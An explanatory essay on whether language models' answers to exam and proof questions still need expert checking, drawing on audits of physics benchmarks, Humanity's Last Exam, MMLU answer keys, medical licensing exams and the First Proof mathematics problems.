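# Whether language models' answers to exam questions still need expert checking

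## What it means to trust a model's exam answer, and the argument for checking it

A large language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word (or piece of a word). They then train it further on tasks whose results they can score, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. Over the past two years or so, developers have also trained models to write out long working before giving an answer, which has made them far better at exams that demand many steps of reasoning. Some of their answers are still wrong, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one. The practical question is whether people trained in the subject should keep checking these answers and, if so, which ones.

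Models in late 2026 score close to full marks on some very hard exams. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions across many subjects, the highest score that the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October was 68%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a refined 1,000-question version.

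### What a model does with a question

When someone types in an exam question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model first writes out its working, which may run to thousands of words, and then writes the visible response, usually a tidy explanation and a final answer. The company running the model may hide the working or show only a summary. Because the picks are random, asking the same question twice can produce two different explanations, and sometimes two different answers.

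Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. Given a question q, the model samples a response r = (j, a), where a is the answer and j is the justification shown to the reader, excluding any hidden reasoning. The reader therefore has j to go on when judging a, but j is a weaker guide than it looks because a justification may not faithfully reflect the reasoning that led to the answer, according to earlier studies that Zhu and colleagues cite.

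Exam questions come in two broad types. A closed-answer question has one definite final answer, such as a number, a formula or an option. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced an exam with multiple-choice and short-answer questions suitable for automated grading. Physics has many collections of closed-answer questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists audit six of them. In all six, a response counts as correct if its final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer, whatever derivation the model used.

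A proof question, such as "Show that the square root of 2 is irrational", already states the conclusion, so the last line of a response doesn't show whether the response is any good, and someone has to judge every step. Many real exam questions fall between proofs and questions that ask only for a final answer, because they ask for a number but also give marks for the working.

### Trust in the average and trust in one answer

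If a model gets 95% on an exam, a person can trust it on average, because about 95 in 100 of its answers to many more questions of the same sort will be right. But they can't tell from the score alone whether a particular answer is right, only that it probably is.

Even when a model is usually right on each question, its chance of getting every answer right falls quickly as the number of questions grows. A model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will make two errors on average in a 40-question exam. If errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of making none. To have a 50% chance of an error-free exam, it would need 98.3% accuracy on each question, and to have a 95% chance, it would need about 99.87%.

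The assumption that errors are independent is probably false, because a model that is weak on one topic will tend to miss several questions on it. If errors cluster this way, the average is still two per paper, but more papers have no errors and the others have more. In the extreme case, nineteen papers in twenty are perfect and every answer in the twentieth is wrong. The average accuracy is still 95%, but that doesn't help the person who has the twentieth paper.

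A model's average score also depends on which questions the exam includes. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam tried every candidate question on leading models and removed those the models could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). As a result, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on it in early 2025, when chatbots scored above 90% on popular tests. A second-year student could have learned little from either figure about o1's answer to a thermodynamics homework problem. Even within one exam, an average can hide large differences between types of question. In the October tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 got 78% of the reasoning questions right and 58% of the knowledge questions.

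Testers can also retire a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) before models answer every question correctly. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index because models had saturated it, meaning that their scores had bunched so close to the top that they no longer separated one model from another. Models can still get a few answers wrong at that point, and somebody may be relying on one of them.

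A model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on another. Ansari and colleagues put each question to a model four times and reported mean@4, the average accuracy over the four attempts, and pass@4, the share of questions the model solved at least once. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, after experts had removed defective questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had a mean@4 of 78.7% and a pass@4 of 91.4%. With 116 questions, that works out to 99 wrong answers in 464 attempts, 59 of them on questions the model got right on another attempt. A person who asks once gets only one of these attempts, so Ansari and colleagues write that mean@4 better reflects a model's "reliability on individual attempts".

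The same thing happens on much easier material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find simple. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated runs and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the 85.8% figure does not carry over to written exams in physics or mathematics. But the results show that a model's single-try score can be well above the share of questions it gets right consistently.

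Average accuracy can overstate the skill of the reader as well as the model. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right on 90% of questions. That reader's verdicts are 90% accurate, even though the reader catches no errors. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a measure that gives wrong answers the same total weight as right ones. The reader in their example scores 1 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same score expected from tossing a coin.

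### Ways of checking an answer

The weakest check compares the final answer with an answer key, the reference answers for the exam. The grader, which makes the comparison, can be a program, another language model or a person. This check takes little work, but it can't be used on a new problem that has no key. Any mistake in the key also makes the check unreliable, and the grader can reject a correct answer because it is in an unfamiliar form. On one question about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P, GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the benchmark's grading program gave the answer zero.

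Checking a model's answer against a key also doesn't test its reasoning, so a right answer reached by wrong reasoning still counts as correct. For example, striking out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the rule is invalid. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Lucky answers are common on multiple-choice exams, since a blind guess among five options is right one time in five. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the number, but it misleads someone who is learning the method or plans to apply it to the next problem.

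Re-deriving the answer means solving the problem without using the model's working, then seeing whether the results agree. This doesn't require an answer key. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions of CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, so their auditors worked out the reference answers themselves. Agreement is good evidence if the two solutions are independent, but weaker if they share a tacit assumption. On one CritPt problem, all four of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts left out the complex phase of certain parameters, and one attempt included the explicit assumption that the parameters were real. A physicist who made the same assumption would have confirmed an incomplete result. Re-derivation also leaves the model's argument unexamined, so a checker who relied on it would accept the 16/64 answer too. It helps little with proof questions, because finding a sound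 proof of a theorem doesn't show that the model's proof is sound.

Reading the argument line by line tests the reasoning itself. The reader checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and whether any theorem or physical law it uses applies under the conditions of the problem. Training matters most for the second check. In a question about an exploding projectile, GPT-5.6-Sol applied a center-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing places in all four attempts. The principle is sound, but the fragments can land at different times, in which case their landing places do not describe the system at any one instant.

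Even a close reader can miss that an argument answers the wrong question when nearly all its lines are correct. In a problem on vacuum diagrams, which are used to keep track of terms in quantum field theory, the model found the right symmetry factors (48, 16 and 128) on every attempt. The problem asked for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals. A reader who followed the algebra without rereading the problem could easily miss the error.

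In an expert check, a person trained in the relevant subfield judges one answer by re-deriving the result or reading the argument step by step. Good experts do some of both, since each method catches some errors that the other misses.

In the strictest check, a person or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies that each step follows from the rules. Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow, specialist work, but it is now much quicker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The program only checks the proof of the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the question. Many exam questions also have no natural formal statement. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than 100 subjects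 by Epoch AI's count, including medicine and the humanities.

### The argument in six premises

The case for keeping experts at work on these answers needs six claims.

1. **Models still get a share of reasoning questions wrong.** After the experts' corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4 on the six physics benchmarks ran from 78.7% to 94.6%, which means between 5 and 21 wrong answers in every 100 attempts. Newer models have appeared since, so the share has to be measured again and again.
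2. **Nothing in the answer reliably marks the wrong ones.** If low stated confidence or a clumsy step gave errors away, people could send the suspicious answers to an expert and accept the rest.
3. **Readers without expertise accept some of the wrong answers.** If ordinary readers noticed the errors unaided, experts would have nothing to add.
4. **Experts catch errors and do more good than harm.** A checker can fail by false acceptance, which is passing a wrong answer, or by false rejection, which is turning down a right one.
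5. **No automatic check does as well.** The rivals here include a second language model as well as formal proof.
6. **The gain is worth the price.** Expert time is scarce, and an hour on one answer is an hour away from something else.

If all six hold for an answer, an expert should check it before anyone relies on it.

As models improve, it gets harder for expert checking to do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 2% of right ones. If a model is 95% accurate, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the expert catches 40 of them and rejects 19 right answers. If the model is 99% accurate, only 10 are wrong, and the same expert catches 8 of them and rejects about 20 right answers.

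More generally, let p be the model's error rate, d the share of wrong answers that the expert catches and h the share of right answers that the expert turns down. Let L be the loss from relying on a wrong answer, M the loss from discarding a right one and C the cost of the check. Then checking an answer pays on average when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·h·M + C.

Even a small chance of error can justify a check if a wrong answer would do enough harm, as it might for a drug dose or a load calculation. A wrong answer on a practice quiz does almost no harm, so almost any effort spent checking it is too much.

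These quantities vary from one answer to the next, and so does whether the premises hold. A doctor reading a model's answer in their own specialty is already an expert, so the premise about untrained readers does not apply. A theorem may need no human to check its steps if it has a machine-checked proof and its formal statement plainly matches the question. If answers contained a reliable warning sign, experts would still need to check the flagged ones, but only those. The argument may therefore hold for a long physics derivation that an engineer is about to rely on, but not for a piece of arithmetic.

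## Model error, grader error or key error: what expert audits found

The first premise is that models still get a share of reasoning questions wrong. A benchmark score does not measure that share directly. If a model scores 47% on an exam, the other 53% of its answers were marked as not matching the answer key. The model may have made a mistake, the grader may have failed to recognize a right answer, or the question or its key may be defective. In 2025 and 2026, several teams of experts rechecked such mismatches to find the cause. In physics, most turned out not to be model errors.

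### Three reasons for a wrong mark

A model error is a wrong answer to a well-posed question with a correct key. GPT-5.6-Sol made one on the vacuum-diagram problem, which asked for the sum of the symmetry factors. The correct answer was 192, but the model added the factors' reciprocals and got 35/384, or about 0.09. This is a natural mistake because physicists normally divide a diagram's contribution by its symmetry factor.

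In a grader error, the question, the key and the model's answer are all sound, but the grader marks the answer wrongly. This happened with the rope tension. The grading program scored answers by how closely their written form resembled the reference, so P/(3√6) got zero even though it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. On a four-part problem about a diver entering the water, another benchmark's grader gave no credit to a response that differed from the key in details such as writing bx/m for (b/m)x. The physicist who reviewed the case for Ansari and colleagues noted that "the two responses are identical."

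A key error is a defect in the question or its reference answer. One CritPt question asks for the ground-state energy, to three decimals, of the Kitaev honeycomb model, which describes interacting spins on a hexagonal lattice. The question sets three coupling constants to 1 but never states the Hamiltonian, the formula for the system's energy. Physicists write the spins either as Pauli matrices or as spin operators half that size, and the question doesn't specify which to use. Each term in the Hamiltonian multiplies two spins, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by writing out the Hamiltonian.

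Other keys are plainly wrong. In a Humanity's Last Exam question about the apparent angles between four stars, the task is to find the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gave −√2, but a cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio can't be negative. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly answered 2 − √2. The question's author had the right algebra but made an arithmetic error in the last line. In a PRISM-Physics question, the reader has to choose whether an electron takes 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds to travel from a source to a detector, but the question gives no distance, speed or timing data. The model replied that the information did not determine an answer, and was marked wrong because the key was 33.

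### The audit of six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, sorted apparent errors in this way across six benchmarks. Three draw on existing exercises and exams: UGPhysics (undergraduate problems), PHYBench (problems up to Physics Olympiad level) and PRISM-Physics (more advanced problems). Specialists wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt. The team used only text questions with a definite final answer.

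They ran GPT-5.6-Sol on the first three benchmarks and HLE-Physics, and collected the 250 questions on which the original grader had accepted none of its answers. The model had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one attempt on the other two. They then matched the questions to physics PhD students by the students' chosen areas of expertise. The students could skip up to 15 questions outside those areas. For each case, they read the question, the reference solution, the model's response and an AI's preliminary review.

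The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was more demanding. Specialists reviewed every question in the audit set, whether or not the model had done well on it. They were asked to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, and to repair faulty questions where they could. The team lacked the people to cover all of CritPt, so it audited 56 of the 70 questions.

The table gives the source of each apparent error, along with GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over repeated attempts before and after the corrections.

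| Benchmark | Key errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

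Of the 308 apparent errors, 194 were key errors (63%), 95 were grader errors (31%) and 19 were model errors (6%). The mix varies a lot between benchmarks. Nearly all the grader errors come from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based programs to compare answers. On the benchmarks with new questions by specialists, the problems were mostly in the questions and keys, perhaps because almost nobody has had a chance to find mistakes in new research-level questions, while students have worked through textbook exercises for years.

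Of the three expert-written benchmarks, CritPt had the most misleading score. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on the full set. The model scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions in their original wording when the auditors used their own reference solutions and a different grading procedure. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised the score to 87.5%. Ansari and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gap to evaluation rather than to flaws in the questions. Without the official solutions, it is hard to say exactly what went wrong in the earlier grading. The high score does have some independent support. Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and its Fable 5.1 model averaged 88.4% on the corrected version.

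The 6% figure is the share of apparent errors that were real model errors, not the model's error rate. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, it counts only questions that the model failed five times in a row. HLE-Physics had eight such errors, but the model's corrected score there was 78.7%, so a single attempt at a sound question was still wrong about one time in five.

The corrections also helped weaker models without making them reliable. On the corrected CritPt questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.6%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, averaged 28.2%. Qwen3.8-27B scored 38.8% on corrected HLE-Physics. It had no web search or other tools, while GPT-5.6-Sol did, so their scores aren't quite comparable. Still, someone who runs a model of that size on their own computer should expect most of its answers to questions like these to be wrong.

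### What the model still got wrong

To see what genuine errors look like, Ansari and colleagues examined the 45 questions (out of 462 in the corrected sets) on which GPT-5.6-Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. They found three recurring patterns.

Sometimes the model answered a similar question instead of the one asked, as it did with the vacuum diagrams. In a PHYBench problem about light from a sodium lamp passing through two slits, all four attempts used the wavelength that the question excluded. The rest of the derivation matched the reference.

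In other cases the model's conclusion was true for most of the allowed range but not all of it. One CMT-Benchmark question describes electrons on a lattice and includes a claim that the system is superconducting. The question allows a value of zero for the hopping strength t, which measures how readily electrons move from site to site. At t = 0 electrons can still form pairs, but they cannot move, so no current flows and the claim is false. The model did not account for this limit and accepted the claim on every attempt. The CritPt answers that left out a complex phase are errors of the same kind.

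The third pattern was using a correct result where its conditions do not hold, such as applying the center-of-mass argument to fragments that land at different times. In a problem on the spectral action, a construction from mathematical physics, three of the four attempts took a minus sign from a published paper. The paper is correct, but it computes a related quantity, and its minus sign does not apply to the one in the problem.

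These errors come from not checking the question's exact wording or a theorem's conditions, rather than from slips in algebra or gaps in the model's knowledge of physics. A reader has to know the conditions to notice the errors. A student who looked up the paper on the spectral action would find the minus sign there and feel reassured that the answer was correct.

### Reasons to doubt the numbers

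The audit has several limits, and they don't all push in the same direction.

On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors reviewed only answers that the original grader had rejected, so no expert checked the model's accepted answers to 252 questions. A wrong answer can be accepted if it matches a wrong key or if the grader is too lenient. The auditors found only 12 model errors on these four benchmarks, so even five wrong answers among the 252 would raise the count by about 40%.

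The team also dropped flawed questions from those four benchmarks instead of repairing them, which cut HLE-Physics from 202 questions to 116. Auditors who found a defect in the question or key classified the case as a key error without having to decide whether the model's answer was right, so some of the model's own mistakes may have been removed too. Ansari and colleagues say the model had produced a correct solution in many of these cases despite the flawed reference, but they give no count. The results on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt are reassuring on this point because the experts kept almost every question and the model still got about 87% right.

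Repairing a faulty question may turn it into a different question. A CMT-Benchmark item about a chain of spins asks which of four statements are true. The original key was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol answered (a) and (b). The auditor found that (b) was true and that (c) was false as written, because it referred to the ordinary correlation between distant spins. The auditor made (c) true by rewriting it to refer to the connected correlation. The new key is (a), (b) and (c), and the model gets the revised question right. The correction seems fair, but the scores before and after it do not measure quite the same thing.

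All the scores are for final answers only. PRISM-Physics includes a method for grading the steps of a derivation, but the team did not use it. The share of responses with a mistake in the working could therefore be higher than the share with a wrong final answer.

The experts also sometimes disagreed with one another. Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions and chose different labels for 56 of them (29%). A third reviewer settled each disagreement. Most were about whether the key or the grader was wrong, which doesn't affect the count of model errors. But in 22 cases, only one of the two reviewers thought the model had made an error. The final count of model errors on these benchmarks was 12, so the third reviewers' decisions mattered a good deal. Only one person reviewed each of the remaining 54 questions and each question in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. The preliminary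 AI review may also have influenced the auditors, although they took responsibility for their own verdicts.

Finally, the corrected scores seem too low, at least on the easier benchmarks. In the audited run on PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, GPT-5.6-Sol attempted each question once. It correctly answered 155 of the 156 questions kept after the audit, according to the original grader's acceptances and the experts' rulings. The team then gave the same model those 156 questions four more times. A language model graded these attempts and marked 42 of the 624 (6.7%) wrong. It marked all four answers wrong on eight questions, but the model had apparently answered at least seven of them correctly in the earlier run.

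Chance could explain some of this, since models' answers vary between attempts, but it would be odd for seven questions to go from right to wrong four times in a row. It seems more likely that the grading model marked some correct answers wrong, or that some keys are wrong on questions the auditors never saw because the model's first answer had matched the key. The true error rate for a strong model on textbook-style physics could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%.

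### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The arguments about Humanity's Last Exam make the physics results less surprising. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI tools for scientists, reviewed the exam's biology and chemistry questions using human readers and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*. Part of the explanation is that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

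The exam's makers responded with their own review of a biology, chemistry and health subset, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They pointed out that the rate depends on the rule for flagging a question, such as whether one dissenting reviewer is enough. The two figures probably can't be reconciled without checking each question, and in medicine and biology some of the disagreement is among the experts themselves. Both figures are large compared with the score differences people use to rank models.

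In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked rationale separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the specialists' judgments alongside the models' results. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to flawed questions, and internal experts chose between the repairs or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts could not establish whether they were valid.

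The 73% figure includes revised questions whose only fault was in the rationale, which doesn't affect scoring, and uncertain questions that may be fine. But wrong answers were common. Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers judged 38.2% of the reference answers invalid in biology and medicine and 36.8% in mathematics.

One of the wrong keys concerned speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a language model. A small "draft" model proposes the next piece of text, and the large "target" model accepts it with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to that piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the draft and target are the same model. The ratio is then 1, so the answer is 1. The key was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles.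 The chips do round differently, but the question was about the algorithm. The person who wrote the key knew the engineering well, and it took a second person who knew the theory to notice the confusion.

Correcting the questions raised every model's score, by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on the full set and by 30 to 40 on the questions whose statement or answer had changed. On those, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, so it still missed almost half of them. This is a worse result than in the physics audit, partly because GPT-5.2 is an older model than GPT-5.6-Sol. The new scores may also be too high, because language models generated some of the candidate repairs, which could have biased the new keys toward the answers that models tend to give. However, experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues did not count agreement among the models as proof that an answer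 was right.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, the refined set of 1,000 questions on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. The other 32% are apparent errors, and the earlier audits give little idea of how many came from the model, the grader or the answer key. A cleaner set should have fewer key errors, so a larger share of the misses should be the model's own, but only an expert review of those misses could confirm this.

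### Using models to find bad keys

Expert audits on this scale are rare because they take so many people. MMLU, a much older multiple-choice benchmark, has more than 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes checking such collections manually as prohibitively expensive. One way to reduce the work is to have models flag suspicious questions and send only those to experts.

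The simplest signal of a possible key error is that many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder published a test of this on MMLU on December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, which differed from the key.

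An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already corrected 34 of the 69 keys. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more errors and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that matched neither the models' answer nor the key.

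One of the disputed questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. But GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. The purchase adds to consumption exactly what it takes from net exports, so GDP does not change, as all twelve models answered. An economics teacher would see the error at once, but it had stayed in one of the most widely used tests of language models.

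Unanimous disagreement with the key had a perfect record on 63 cases, which makes it an excellent source of leads, but it misses most errors. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and the twelve models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. The signal would have missed the other 51, or 60%, because at least one model picked the option in the faulty key or the models split among themselves. An auditor who relied on it would have a cleaner key but wouldn't know how many errors were left.

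The perfect record also doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies the same idea to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 of them (8.9%), every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. The paper treats these only as possible key errors, because models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong by the key, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% to 27% expected if their errors were unrelated. Some of that overlap will come from bad keys, but a person still has to check each question before anyone changes its answer.

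In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) checked the answer keys of some statistics exams. They gave the exams to 15 models, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right, and compared the flagged questions with the original exam papers. They found two wrong answers in the keys, both for a 2011 Arkansas high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One question asked students to name three sampling methods in order, and the key reversed the first two.

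Most of the other flagged questions had sound keys. Some were hard. Others depended on an image, or on a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen, because McGee and colleagues submitted each question separately. A model that replied that it lacked the information got no credit. This helps explain why accuracy on these fairly elementary exams was only 55% to 78%. Some of the apparent errors therefore occurred because the experimenters had left out part of the question, not because the model or the key was wrong.

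When nobody manually reviews the errors a model reports, the model's own mistakes can be presented as findings. In November 2026 a post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, read a few of the entries on papers he knew. The first supposed error was a statement that simulations match observations of how galaxies' chemical makeup changes over time. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but he didn't consider it an error because evidence supported it. The model's proposed correction relied on a single calibration that researchers in the field generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are the AI's own. The true proportion is unknown, because Torrey checked only a handful and research papers are harder to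 judge than exam keys.

### Professional exams

Research-level physics benchmarks are very different from the questions most people ask. Professional entrance exams are closer, and examiners have more reason to get the answer keys right because candidates' careers depend on the results.

García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) tested models on Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts. The best of these twelve combinations answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%), leaving 44 apparent errors. They ran each combination only once, so the score could shift a little on a second run, and newer models might well do better.

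Questions with images were harder. When the models received the image, their odds of answering correctly were about a third of their odds on other questions. For example, a model with a 5% error rate on text questions has odds of 19 to 1. A third of that is a little over 6 to 1, which is an error rate of 14%. Kelly and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors on much easier questions were also on those with images.

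Questions that were harder for people tended to be harder for models, but the correlation was only 0.40. A model may struggle with a question that a candidate finds easy, so it would be risky to check only the answers to questions that look hard.

Multiple-choice exams may also overstate the models' ability. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave fourteen models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. The best score on questions from the US licensing exam was 94.7%, almost the same as in Spain. When they withheld the answer options on the three benchmarks where this was possible, average accuracy across the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

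Model error does not explain all of that fall. A question written with four options can have several reasonable answers when they are removed, and the grader was another language model comparing free text with the key. No panel of doctors checked the rejected answers the way the physicists did, so it is unclear how much an audit would change the 49%. But a patient or student who types in a question usually has no answer options to include, so the 94.7% does not apply to them.

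### The error rate that remains

The first premise holds, but error rates vary widely with the type of question. For a strong model in 2026, the rate of genuine error on closed-answer questions seems to be from under 1% to 7% on textbook-style physics, around 13% on specialist questions in condensed matter and research physics, and perhaps 20% on the physics in Humanity's Last Exam. On a professional multiple-choice exam it is about 5%, if the answer keys are right. Mid-sized models do far worse. All these figures describe models that were already a few months old by December 2026, and the newest models probably make fewer errors.

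The differences affect when a check is worthwhile. The imaginary expert in the previous section caught 80% of wrong answers and rejected 2% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers to questions like those in HLE-Physics, at a 20% error rate, that expert would catch 160 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. Among 1,000 answers to textbook exercises, if the error rate is 1%, the same expert would catch 8 wrong answers and reject about 20 right ones.

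Getting even this far took experts. Most of the people who wrote the faulty keys were also specialists, so expertise alone did not prevent the errors. The auditors had a second look at the question, another answer to compare with the key (often a model's), and enough time to work out which was right. A mismatch between a model's answer and the key shows only that at least one of them is probably wrong. To settle the cases that determined the error rate, someone had to know that two conventions for a spin differ by a factor of two, or that electrons that cannot hop cannot carry a current.

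## Confident proofs that turned out to be wrong

In the physics audits, experts could usually settle a dispute by working out the right answer. On proof questions they have to read the argument, which makes the error rate harder to measure. The best figures come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved themselves but not yet published.

### Ten problems in February 2026

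On February 5, 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medalist Martin Hairer, posted the first ten problems of *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which they took from their own research. Most were lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove a larger one. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that the team had not posted online, although a short sketch for problem 1 turned out to be on Hairer's homepage. The team encrypted its solutions and released them on February 13.

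Just before publishing the problems, the team tried them on Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, asking for complete and rigorous answers. The models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed. On problem 6, however, ChatGPT replied that it could not answer the question and offered a weaker result, which was correct. Gemini claimed to have a proof but became vague where it needed to finish the argument.

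In some of the wrong answers, the models solved an easier problem. Problem 3 was to find a Markov chain, a process that hops at random between states, with a particular long-run distribution. The hopping probabilities could not be defined using the formulas that define that distribution. The models' best answer was the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a textbook method that uses those formulas to build the chain. Lauren Williams, who set the problem, had ruled out answers of this kind because the method works for any distribution.

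On problem 1, Hairer saw a model falsely assume that two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent, then reach a false conclusion by valid steps. A reader who checked only whether each line followed from the one before would have accepted the proof.

Mohammed Abouzaid's comments on problem 8 show that an error can be hard for a specialist to find even when it is easy to see once pointed out. The problem asks whether a certain kind of surface made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed. The models showed how to smooth the surface near each corner and then tried to fit the local pieces together. One proof never discussed whether the choices made at the corners and along the edges were compatible, so Abouzaid knew that it had a gap before he found where it was. After a careful reading, he found it in the third step of the main proof, where the model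 had assumed that one can choose neighborhoods of the edges that don't overlap the neighborhoods of the corners. But every edge ends at a corner, so these neighborhoods always overlap.

### OpenAI's proof of problem 2

On February 14, OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten problems, made with an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company believed six of them had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). The company had at first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind because of the organizers' official commentary and further analysis by others. It did not describe the error or name anyone who had found it.

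Paul Nelson of Aarhus University, who set problem 2, published an explanation of where ChatGPT 5.2 Pro's attempts at it went wrong. OpenAI's internal model may have gone wrong somewhere else, but Nelson's explanation shows how a false proof of this statement can look sound.

The problem concerns integrals that number theorists use to study L-functions, which are related to the Riemann zeta function. Each integral combines two functions, W and V. The question is whether a single W works for every member π of a large family of objects, meaning that for each π, some V makes the integral finite and nonzero. In some attempts, ChatGPT chose a different W for each π, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. Only some of these answers included a note that this was a weaker problem.

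In its best attempt, ChatGPT chose a suitable W and correctly reduced the problem to showing that one particular integral is not zero. An integral like this adds up many complex numbers, which might cancel out. The model tried to choose V so that all the numbers were equal, since equal nonzero numbers can't cancel. Nelson explains that this is impossible. In the simplest case the integral is a version of a Gauss sum, a classical object in number theory. If ζ is the complex number one-fifth of the way around the unit circle, one Gauss sum is

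ζ − ζ² − ζ³ + ζ⁴ = √5.

The four terms are all different, but their sum is not zero. Similarly, the integral in problem 2 can be nonzero, as the model's proof requires, but not for the reason given there.

Nelson located the error by looking for the first place where the proof claimed more about V than is true in general. That place was a condition in what the model called the "standard Howe-vector existence result", and the condition never holds. A reader from another field would have little reason to check a result with that name.

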